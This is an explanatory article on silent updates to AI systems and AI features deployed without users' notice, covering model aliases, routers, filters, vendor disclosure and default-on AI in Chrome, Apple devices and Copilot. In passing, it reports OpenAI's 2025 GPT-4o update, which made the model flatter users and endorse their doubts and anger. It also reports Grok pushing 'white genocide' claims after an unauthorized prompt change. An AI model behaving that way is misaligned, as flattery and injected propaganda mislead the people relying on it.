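# Silent AI updates and unnoticed deployment

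## How AI features and models reach users through updates

A silent update occurs when a vendor, the company that supplies an artificial intelligence (AI) model or software containing one, changes how the system behaves without publicly tying the change to a named version and a date. An unnoticed deployment occurs when AI functionality is in use without the knowledge of the people who use it, are responsible for it or oversee it. Both result from the ordinary way software now reaches customers.

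Customers once chose which version of a program to install. A firm that bought version 4 kept it until somebody there decided to change it, and the version number identified the code on its machines. Online services moved the program onto the vendor's computers, where every customer uses whatever copy the vendor is running that day. Programs that stayed on the customer's machine began to fetch their own updates. Vendors had good reasons for these changes. They can close a security hole everywhere at once, even for customers who would never have installed a patch. They can also maintain one version instead of dozens, and try a change on a few users before giving it to the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were easy to deliver as online services because the strongest of them need far more hardware than a home or an office has. Customers no longer decide when to update,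 so they have lost a natural occasion to check what is new.

### AI models in Windows Update

Copilot+ PCs, for example, are recent Windows computers with a chip suited to AI. They run small models on the device, and Microsoft publicly lists these models as "AI components". One of them, Phi Silica, is a language model that summarises and rewrites text. Microsoft released nine versions of it for PCs with Qualcomm processors between April 2025 and January 2026. Windows Update downloads and installs each version automatically, and the owner can find its number afterwards in the update history.

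Finding out what a new version does differently is harder. Microsoft's *KB5124892* (2026), the notice for an August 2026 release of Phi Silica, says of the contents only that the update "includes improvements". Microsoft's *Release history of AI components* repeatedly lists a single notice number for the image search, semantic analysis and content extraction components. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) reported new models every few weeks, with no visible changes and no detailed account of their contents. The owner of such a PC therefore has an update's exact version number and date but almost no information about how it changes behaviour.

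Two PCs with the same Windows version number can have different functions active for a while. Microsoft usually turns new features on gradually, with timing that varies by region, hardware and software configuration, according to Pureinfotech's article on the August 2026 update, *KB5121003 (build 26200.9168) for Windows 11 drops* (2026). That update also lets owners of Copilot+ PCs uninstall the component that generates images.

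### One request, from the app to the answer

When a model runs on the vendor's computers, the user has no version number to look up, and many things besides the model affect the result. If an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, for example, the served system is everything that affects the answer she gets.

A user's request starts in the app, whose vendor decides which model and settings go with her subscription. One product name can cover several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol, the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

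Before the employee's words reach any model, the app puts a system prompt in front of them, which gives standing instructions about tone, facts and conduct. In a vendor's own app, the vendor writes this prompt and can change it at will. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says in *System prompts* that it periodically revises the prompt in its apps. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies only to some of the chats with web search turned off. For some models, it has published several dated prompts under one model name. OpenAI also kept the name on the screen the same when it revised the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model more conversational, a change listed in its *Model Release Notes*.

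Next, a router may choose which of several models will answer. The vendor sets the router's rules, though a business customer can sometimes influence them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was using its router to move conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model better suited to them, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In March 2026 it began moving paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, which users could not select from the menu. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model uses to think before it answers. OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It lowered the time slightly again on 3 February, and the model's name stayed the same both times.

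The request then reaches the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns input into output. For most commercial models, only the vendor can change the weights, but some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify a copy. Whether the model's name changes along with its weights depends on the vendor's naming policy. The model uses its weights to calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text, and separate software, called the sampling logic, picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers when nothing has been updated, so one odd answer is poor evidence of an update.

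Filters, which vendors often call safety classifiers, check the request and the reply. The vendor trains and adjusts them, again without changing the model's name. They can react to material the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's apps check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. If a filter flags the contract, the employee may get a refusal or a fallback, in which another, usually less capable, model answers in place of the one she chose. In Anthropic's apps this switch is on by default, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can miss a switch if it is recorded somewhere they don't usually look. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, described how this affected outside testers of Claude Fable 5. In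 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, flagged prompts went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had been testing.

The model may also use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Vendors add and remove these tools, and administrators and companies that build on a model can often connect or block them. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking without changing either model's name. All these parts shape the summary the employee sees, but the model name beside it, if there is one, identifies at most one of them.

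### Aliases, snapshots and pinning

Businesses often reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. For example, a company that sells contract-review software can have its program send each contract to a vendor's API, along with the name of a model and the company's own system prompt, and receive a summary back. Such a company is a deployer, an organisation that uses a vendor's AI system in its work or builds a product on it.

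The model name in a request determines whether the vendor can switch the deployer to a different version. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the vendor can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it in June, August, October and November 2026, each time recording the change in its *Changelog* and advising developers to use a different model for production work. Pinning means choosing a snapshot, so that the model does not change when the alias moves. A deployer who pins gives up automatic improvements but gets time to test a new version before adopting it.

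A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For older Claude models, a name with a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, is a snapshot, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest one. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview* in September 2025. From the 4.6 generation onwards, it dropped the dates, and the short name became the snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic calls the belief that `claude-sonnet-4-6` moves "a common misconception". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how vendors disclose changes after release, gives that name as an example of an alias in one passage and describes names of its generation as immutable in another. OpenAI's reference page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists one undated name as the default snapshot and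 offers no dated version. All nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined had versioned identifiers of some sort, five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and two published a central list showing which snapshots their aliases currently pointed to.

Even when a vendor fully honours pinning, it fixes only the model. Anthropic undertakes not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but warns that changes to the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can produce minor differences in behaviour. A customer who notices something odd on a previously stable model should suspect these changes first. The differences can also be larger. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how images were encoded for both models. Results on visual tasks improved, the model names stayed the same, and OpenAI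 advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

A deployer can postpone a change of model by pinning a version, and can prepare for the change, but cannot avoid it indefinitely without a special arrangement with the vendor. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement. OpenAI says it retires old versions because their use has declined, and to improve reliability and simplify the choice for developers. It emails customers who are still using them.

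A stable API does not guarantee stable behaviour. A copy of OpenAI's API reference hosted by Apidog counts changes in how a model responds to the same prompt between snapshots as backwards-compatible. The deployer's program keeps running without an error message even if the model's output has changed.

### Three routes into use

AI changes reach users by three routes. First, the vendor can add an AI feature to software people already have and leave it on unless the user or an administrator turns it off. On 9 October 2026, for example, OpenAI added predictions of the user's next message to the desktop app of Codex, its programming assistant, for personal Pro subscribers. The predictions stay on until the user turns them off in the settings. Second, the vendor can replace a model but keep its name, so that the same button, or the same line in a deployer's program, uses different weights. Third,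 the vendor can keep the weights but change the system prompt, the router, the reasoning effort, the filters or the tools.

Abraham and Bucknall group changes slightly differently, into changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and changes at the surface. Surface changes are differences between a vendor's chatbot and its API, or the substitution of one model for another in mid-conversation. Their scheme starts from a model already in service, so it doesn't cover newly added functions. But their main observation, that rules for AI attach mostly to the weights while many changes happen elsewhere, still applies. If a customer asks only whether the model is still the same, the vendor can truthfully say yes even when the system behaves differently.

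### What each party can see

The vendor knows the most, since it has records of weights, prompts, filters and routing rules. Customers often reach a model through a reseller or host, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Together AI that runs other firms' models on its own computers and sells access to them. A host can make changes that the vendor did not. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter, on by default, that OpenAI's own API lacks. Hosts can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, called quantisation, which saves memory but can alter the output. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI stated the precision for each model. Hosts and vendors may also retire a model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September.

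A deployer can see the model name it requested, the model name returned with the answer, its own system prompt and logs, and whatever the vendor publishes or emails. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that if the deployer has turned on the fallback option, the reply also names the fallback model that answered. That option is off by default in the API, unlike in the apps. The deployer cannot see the vendor's filters or routing rules, and it gets no proof of which model answered. The name in the reply is the vendor's own statement, and Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that gave outsiders a way to check that the system behind it matched the one in the published safety tests.

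Administrators manage software for an organisation's staff through settings and permissions. In its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, for example, OpenAI directs administrators to the settings and roles that determine which members can use a new model. These controls apply to named models and particular functions. They help only when the vendor has provided a setting for the model or function and the administrator knows that the model or function exists.

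End users see a product name and perhaps a model label. Seven of the vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's sample ran both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using at a given time. People who use a deployer's product may see only the deployer's brand, not whose model it runs on. A regulator that relies on public documents and its own trials knows little more, though the law may allow it to demand further records. It can question the chatbot as any member of the public can, but it cannot safely infer from the replies how the same vendor has configured the API on which a bank or hospital has built a service.

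## What makes an update silent and a deployment unnoticed

An update is silent if the vendor has published nothing about it, and a deployment is unnoticed by anyone who doesn't know it happened. Often only one of these is true. Most users may be unaware of a change even though the vendor published it, and users can spot a change that the vendor never mentioned.

### Three wordings of one definition

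Abraham and Bucknall's main text defines a silent update as a change to a system in service that materially affects what users experience, without matching public disclosure. Their abstract describes it as a change "without public disclosure, a version increment, or re-evaluation". In their table of terms, they drop the word "materially" but count a change as disclosed only if the disclosure links it to a named version and an effective date.

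These wordings classify some updates differently. The main text adds that an update is not silent if public documentation, versioning information or re-evaluation accompanies it. Read literally, this means an update would not count as silent if a vendor changed a filter, retested it in private and told nobody. The table's wording would count that update as silent, but because it omits "materially", it would also count the correction of a spelling mistake in a system prompt. A workable definition needs both parts: a silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and has no public disclosure tying it to a named version and a date.

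An update is not silent if a dated public notice names the model as users know it, even if a tester still cannot tell which snapshot was running. Abraham and Bucknall are stricter in their scorecard of vendors' disclosures, where they do not accept a family label such as "GPT-5" as identifying the version behind a chatbot. Applying their standard here would stretch the term "silent" too far, because it would cover OpenAI's cut to the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, even though the company published the date, the model's name and the change.

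Microsoft turns features on gradually, so the date of a notice may also differ from the date a particular PC changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a harder case, a diagnostic system whose copies at two hospitals receive separate updates based on local data. A doctor who works at both could enter the same symptoms and get two different diagnoses, and no single version and date would describe both copies.

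The definition applies to all three of Abraham and Bucknall's layers: model, system and surface. The model layer includes further training, quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). The system layer includes prompts, filters, routers, tools, the components that fetch documents for the model, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments that the model processes.

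An undisclosed change to a filter can therefore be as silent as retraining. The surface layer is better understood as the place where users may see the result of a change made in another layer. For example, a vendor that swaps models in mid-conversation does so with a router, which belongs to the system layer. Silent updates can also happen on a user's own PC, although Abraham and Bucknall treat them as limited to hosted models. Windows Update replaces Phi Silica on the PC itself, and a vendor could change a model there just as silently.

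### What "materially" leaves open

Abraham and Bucknall object that rules for AI rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without specifying when a vendor must disclose a change. They propose more specific triggers, but their own definition has the same weakness. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) defines a materially relevant change as one significant enough, in a particular context of use, to matter for the system's governance and for whether people are justified in relying on it.

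If an update's importance depends on who uses the model and for what, no list of components or single percentage can determine whether the update is material. A warmer tone makes no difference to a firm that uses a model to extract totals from invoices, but it may matter a lot to somebody who confides in a chatbot every evening. A vendor with millions of customers cannot know all their circumstances. Announcing every update would not solve the problem either. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users would be overwhelmed by unimportant information, and that halting updates would leave systems unfit for a changing world.

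So the vendor has to choose what to announce, and it can choose wrongly in good faith. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more likely to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Because the definition depends on what an update does rather than on what the vendor expected, a vendor can make a silent update without realising it.

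### Four questions about notice

An unread disclosure should count as disclosure, but not as notice to the people who never saw it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. With so few readers, the informed-minority hypothesis probably doesn't hold for licence agreements. This respectable defence of disclosure says that in a competitive market, a few attentive buyers can discipline sellers on behalf of everyone else. Release notes probably have keener readers, such as programmers whose products may break and journalists looking for a story.

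Four questions help to separate the ways in which notice can fail:

1. Did the vendor publish the change?
2. Did the news reach the person whom the change affects?
3. Could that person learn from it what had changed in the system's behaviour?
4. Did it come in time for that person to act?

Whether an update is silent depends only on publication. The other questions concern failures that Ferrario and Hatherley also describe. Information may be buried in technical documents, scattered across departments, or too technical or abstract for its reader. A clinician may have access to an update's documentation but have no realistic chance to read it during acute care.

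An update can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, Microsoft publishes a notice for each Phi Silica update, but the notices contain almost nothing about behaviour. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the GPT-4o update contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

The reverse happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed its system prompt without announcing it, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed at once, and the replies stopped within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the cause late the next day. Until then the public could see that Grok was behaving strangely but not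 why. The definition sets no deadline for disclosure, so it leaves open whether an update still counts as silent after a late explanation. This one is best described as silent until xAI explained it.

Even with prompt and clear notice, users may not know why a system's answers have changed. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity, meaning that an expert cannot explain why the current version gives a different answer than the previous version did for the same input. Suppose a doctor sees two patients who are alike in all relevant ways, one before an update and one after, and the system diagnoses them differently. A good notice would alert the doctor that the software may have caused the difference, but it would not show which diagnosis to believe, because the newer version is not necessarily more accurate.

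### Unnoticed by whom

A deployment is unnoticed if any one group among its users, the people responsible for it or its overseers doesn't know about it, so anyone who calls a deployment unnoticed should say who didn't notice. Missing an update is different from missing a deployment. For example, a clerk who knows that a language model sorts the post, but not that the vendor replaced the model last week, has missed only the update.

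The definition leaves out people whom a system affects but who don't use it. If the recruiter, the employer and the regulator all know that software ranked the job applications, the deployment does not count as unnoticed, even if an applicant doesn't know. The four questions about notice do cover the applicant, since they are about the person whom the change affects.

### Secrecy, consent and permission

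A silent update is not necessarily secret, meaning deliberately hidden, because the vendor may have forgotten to write a notice or thought the change too small to need one. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a low score for disclosure is not evidence of deceptive intent. Outsiders can search the public record for a notice, but they usually need evidence from inside the company to prove a motive. Grok's prompt change may have been secret as well as silent, because xAI said the change had circumvented the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

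Being told about an update is also different from consenting to it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions around major model releases, found that users saw these releases not only as technical upgrades but also as changes to trust, access, continuity and emotional attachment in systems they knew well. These users knew about the new models, but that gave them no say in the change. The study recommends that vendors keep established models available during a transition where they can. Conversely, a customer who accepts terms that allow future updates has agreed, at least formally, to changes she may never hear about.

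When employees use an AI tool without their employer's approval or knowledge, the deployment is unnoticed because the people responsible for the work are unaware of it, even though the employees know what they are using. Better vendor notices would not help, because the tool did not arrive through a vendor's update. If the employer knows about the tool and does nothing, its use is unapproved but not unnoticed.

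AI companies also use models internally, sometimes before any customer can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists examples of the company's internal use of Mythos 5, including translating prompts for safety evaluations. Such use is a deployment, because the model does real work, but it isn't a silent update, because it changes nothing in the products customers already have. If a regulator with a duty to oversee such use doesn't know about it, the deployment is unnoticed by that regulator, even if many of the company's staff know.

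### Four invented cases

A hospital's records software has always filled in discharge letters from templates. The vendor emails the hospital's software administrator to say that a language model will write the first drafts from Monday, and gives the model's version. The vendor publishes no notice, and the administrator does not pass the message on.

The update is silent because an email to one customer is not a public disclosure. This classification is a little harsh on the vendor, which told the person the hospital had appointed to receive such messages, but it is useful to a researcher or regulator, who would find no public record of the change. The deployment is unnoticed by the doctors, who sign the letters without knowing that a model drafted them, but not by the administrator. If the vendor had also put the email on its website, the update would no longer be silent, but the doctors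 would still not know about the model. It is unclear from the definitions whether the hospital, as an organisation, knew.

An update can go unnoticed when it is disclosed deep in a long technical document. For example, a translation company might publish a 300-page report on its new model, with one sentence on page 212 giving the date from which the model will leave out passages it classifies as repetitive.

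This update is not silent, because the version, the date and the change in behaviour are all public, but most customers will not notice it. Experts sometimes catch such passages. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that researchers protested within hours about a paragraph in the 319-page document on Claude Fable 5 that disclosed a hidden safeguard, and that Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. But that safeguard threatened the researchers' own work. If the change disclosed on page 212 mainly harms tenants who translate letters from their landlords, perhaps nobody with the time and skill to find it will look. The definition sets no minimum prominence for a disclosure, and a vendor could exploit that.

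A vendor stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model answers faster. This changes one answer in a thousand, and the vendor publishes nothing about it.

Real compression can alter far more answers than this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six ways of quantising language models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the original, but with five of the six methods many answers, up to 13.6 per cent, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 50 of these "flips" go each way, the score stays the same although 100 answers have changed. Flips happen mostly where the model's two best options were almost tied, so that a slight disturbance reverses their order. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the answers gained and lost separately. It found that a standard measure of the distance between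 two models predicts how many answers will differ, but predicts whether they will be better or worse only under some conditions.

A change in one answer in a thousand may be too small to attribute to the update, because a restart, a change in the software that runs the model, or a different grouping of requests can also flip answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those expected from these other causes.

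If the difference does stand out, its importance depends on which questions it affects. A service that answers ten million questions a day would give 10,000 altered answers. Few people would call that material if the questions were about films and recipes, but pharmacists would if most of them concerned the dose of one drug. It is unclear whether the update meets the definition until somebody finds out which answers changed and who relied on them. Users will almost certainly not notice the update, because each of them sees only the new answer, not the one the old version would have given.

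**A change that only improves answers.** A vendor corrects some of a model's important mistakes, introduces no new ones and publishes nothing.

An update can make a system more accurate overall and still mislead users who don't know what changed. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a system's advice on elderly patients. The developer replaces the system with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may follow its bad advice.

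In an online game that tested the idea, paid workers had to decide when to accept the recommendations of an AI assistant that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and declining one earned nothing. Accepting everything would also earn nothing on average, so workers had to learn where the assistant failed. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers did better than they would have done with the old version if the update introduced no new errors, but worse if it did, because they had to relearn when to trust the assistant.

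Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right. Ordinary retraining can fall far short of this. In one test on predicting hospital deaths, the new model was better overall but was right in only 40 per cent of the cases the old model had got right.

Even if the vendor meets the standard, the update is silent, because the definition depends on whether behaviour changed materially, not on whether anyone was harmed. The update may also go unnoticed, and users who learned to overrule the model on certain questions may then keep overruling it when it is right. Based on the game, users would probably still gain on balance, so silence about a true improvement is a lesser fault than silence about new errors. But users will disagree about whether many changes are improvements. A chatbot that flatters people less is better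 by OpenAI's standards but may seem worse to someone who liked the flattery.

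## AI features switched on by default in existing software

An AI feature that a vendor switches on by default in existing software can easily be an unnoticed deployment, because it starts working without its users deciding to turn it on. It need not be a silent update, since vendors often document the features they enable this way.

### Why people keep a default

Defaults work partly through inertia, since a person who mildly dislikes a new feature can keep putting off dealing with it. Some people also take the default as advice, assuming that the maker of a phone knows which settings suit most owners. Opting out also takes effort, because the user has to learn that the feature exists, find the setting and work out what else it controls. In Gmail, for example, the one setting that turns off all AI features also turns off the spelling and grammar checks, according to Consumer Reports' *How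 to Turn Off AI Tools*.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults. On average, making an option the default shifted choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would take an option when they had to ask for it, an effect of that size means about three-quarters would end up with it when they had to decline it. Results varied widely between studies, and defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

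The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Researchers have mainly debated the size of this bias for nudges, a wider group of techniques that change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) put the average effect of all kinds of nudge at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, and arrived at 0.04, close to nothing. Their result was inconclusive for nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, and they accepted that some nudges might work even if the average one does not.

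The average effect of reminders, labels and defaults is a poor guide to the effect of defaults alone, but there is good evidence about defaults from outside the laboratory. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) used records covering the Danish population and estimated that about 85 per cent of savers were passive, meaning they let their total savings rise when pension contributions were automatic. Defaults can therefore change what many people end up with, though the size of the effect depends on the case. They also affect programmers, as when users of Claude Code kept a lower default for reasoning effort. But none of this research measures how many people keep an AI feature they would have refused if asked.

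### A model installed by Chrome

A vendor can install an AI model, activate it or send it data, and can do any one of these without the other two. Complaints about default-on AI often don't distinguish between them. Installing a model puts its weights on the user's device, where they take up storage. Activating it makes it process something, such as a message or a web page. Sending data exposes the user's material to whoever runs the receiving computer.

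The privacy researcher Alexander Hanff documented Google's Chrome browser installing an AI model in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April 2026, he created a clean Chrome profile, a separate store of browser data, on a Mac for an automated audit of websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, and no person ever used the profile. Six days later, Hanff found that it contained about 4 GB of weights for Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for on-device use. According to the operating system's log of file changes, Chrome had installed them on 24 April in 14 minutes and 28 seconds.

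The test, on a single machine, showed that Chrome can install the model without any action by the user. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* soon reported similar behaviour. Its reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second, nor on a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted the folder from the first Mac, the file came back several minutes later.

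Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powers scam detection and developer tools without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it from devices that run low on resources. In February 2026, Google also began adding a switch to Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff was therefore wrong, at least about people who already had the switch, when he wrote that they could stop the downloads only by using Chrome's experimental options, using tools meant for companies, or uninstalling the browser.

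He also argued that the download starts before the user has a setting to refuse it. He based this on a single internal flag that controls both the background download and the display of the settings, but that suggests the two arrive together. Even so, the setting is little use to someone who does not know about it or the download.

The switch has not ended the complaints. A 12 May update to Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome's silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) advised readers to turn off Chrome's AI features but noted that the files had returned for some users after browser updates. Hanff later reported, in That Privacy Guy's *Posts tagged "chrome"*, that Google had moved the switch and deleted a sentence in the settings that promised the model ran without sending data to Google's servers. The deletion removed an assurance that users may have relied on, though it does not prove that Google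 had begun to collect anything.

According to That Privacy Guy, the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar, the browser's most visible AI feature, sends queries to Google's servers instead of using Gemini Nano. Someone who found the model on her disk might wrongly conclude that AI Mode kept her searches on her own computer. Deleting the model would not affect AI Mode.

Installing the model uses data and energy even if nobody runs it. A 4 GB download can be expensive on a metered connection. Hanff estimates that each download emits 0.06 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that all of them together emit between 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes. The total is much less certain than the figure for one device because Google does not publish the number of recipients, so Hanff assumed between 100 million and a billion.

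### Apple Intelligence after an update

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for writing, summaries and images, shows how a vendor can reverse a user's earlier choice. Until January 2025, owners of supported devices had to turn it on themselves. Starting with iOS 18.3 and the matching iPad and Mac versions, Apple turned it on by default. According to heise online's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*, those versions at first seemed to leave the features off for people who had already disabled them.

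The next update, iOS 18.3.1, switched Apple Intelligence back on for some of these people, including on devices in heise online's newsroom. It also downloaded about 6 GB of language models. After the update, a screen introduced Apple Intelligence and offered only a "Continue" button, which apparently activated it. MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) reported the same behaviour with iOS 18.3.2 in March. heise online left open whether Apple did this by mistake or on purpose. The recurrence in the following update makes an isolated mistake less likely, but does not establish what Apple intended.

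Owners received a notice when the change happened, but they could not refuse the change on that screen. They had to go to the settings afterwards to undo it a second time.

Apple changed the controls again in 2026 with iOS 27. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* compared the settings screens and found a switch for all of Apple Intelligence in iOS 26 but none in the first test version of iOS 27. In September a user of the finished version reported that the switch was still missing and that the upgrade had turned the features back on for people who had disabled them. The user could still block writing assistance through Screen Time, the settings that parents use to limit what their children do on a phone.

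Restrictions of this kind existed before iOS 27. On an earlier support page, Apple explains how to block Writing Tools, image creation and ChatGPT separately in Screen Time, once the owner has turned on content and privacy restrictions. Apple's documentation therefore confirms the separate controls, but the evidence that the finished iOS 27 has no overall switch comes from users. If they are right, owners can still turn off particular functions, but they have to know which ones exist and may have to return to the settings when Apple adds another.

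### New companies behind Microsoft 365 Copilot

An office administrator may set the defaults for thousands of people. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other business software, normally uses OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on its own Azure computers. According to Microsoft's *AI models overview*, data sent to models that Microsoft hosts does not leave the company. In January 2026, Microsoft also began making Anthropic's models available by default, with Anthropic acting as a subprocessor, which means it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf.

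Microsoft's switch for Anthropic's models appeared in administrators' settings on 8 December 2025, and the change took effect gradually from 7 January 2026. The switch was on by default for most commercial customers but off in the European Union, the UK and European Free Trade Association countries. Data that Anthropic's models process falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the region. Administrators elsewhere could opt out, but Microsoft warned that some features might then become unavailable.

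The setting permits Copilot to send data to Anthropic's Claude models, but turning it on does not send any. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, the builder has to select a Claude model, and in Researcher, which compiles reports, a user can choose "Try Claude". Microsoft also said that Copilot would show when it was using a Claude model, so an attentive employee could notice the change even if the administrator had missed it.

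The regional rules later became harder to follow. A notice from Microsoft (2026), dated 30 April, said that Anthropic's models would come to Copilot in Word during May, on by default in most of the world and off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. But Microsoft also has a separate setting for Anthropic models in its office apps for these European customers, which is on by default for organisations whose Microsoft 365 account dates from after 25 March 2026. Two firms in Lyon could therefore start with different defaults if one opened its account in February and the other in April. The page describes this setting as separate from the general one for Anthropic, but also warns that customers lose access to Anthropic's models unless they enable Anthropic as a subprocessor. These statements are hard to reconcile, so an administrator would do well to check the actual setting.

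In July Microsoft did much the same with models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), published on 9 July, gave administrators until 24 July to select "No users". If they did nothing, Microsoft would enable the models for eligible customers. Copilot was to offer GPT-5.6 from both OpenAI's computers and Azure, so the model's name alone would not show which company received an employee's prompt. On 26 August, *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's infrastructure could now handle some Copilot requests, though Azure was still the usual route.

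Fifteen days may be enough for a company with staff who watch for such notices, but it is short for a small firm whose only administrator is on holiday. Microsoft says it automatically notifies administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK when it changes its list of subprocessors, while administrators elsewhere have to sign up. Customers outside Europe, for whom Anthropic's models were on by default, therefore had less automatic notice of changes to that list, although Microsoft also announces new features in its administrators' message centre.

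In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff, including writing assistants, summaries and virtual assistants. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* quotes an email in which the support desk explained that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could do itself. The desk was still assessing how much data the features shared and considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew. Email and calendar apps stayed available.

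Parliament officials called the measure temporary and advised members to check the AI settings on their private phones, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). The advice was sensible, because a member who reads work email on her own phone can expose the same documents there. The decision reflects a judgment that features which may send confidential drafts elsewhere should stay off until somebody has checked them, a rule that an institution with its own technical staff can apply. It is not evidence that any data had leaked.

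### Two lawsuits over defaults

The first of two prominent lawsuits over AI defaults mostly concerns money. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it had added Copilot to home subscriptions. The yearly price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for a Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for a Family plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft gave about 2.7 million subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. They could also choose a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they saw this option only after they had begun to cancel.

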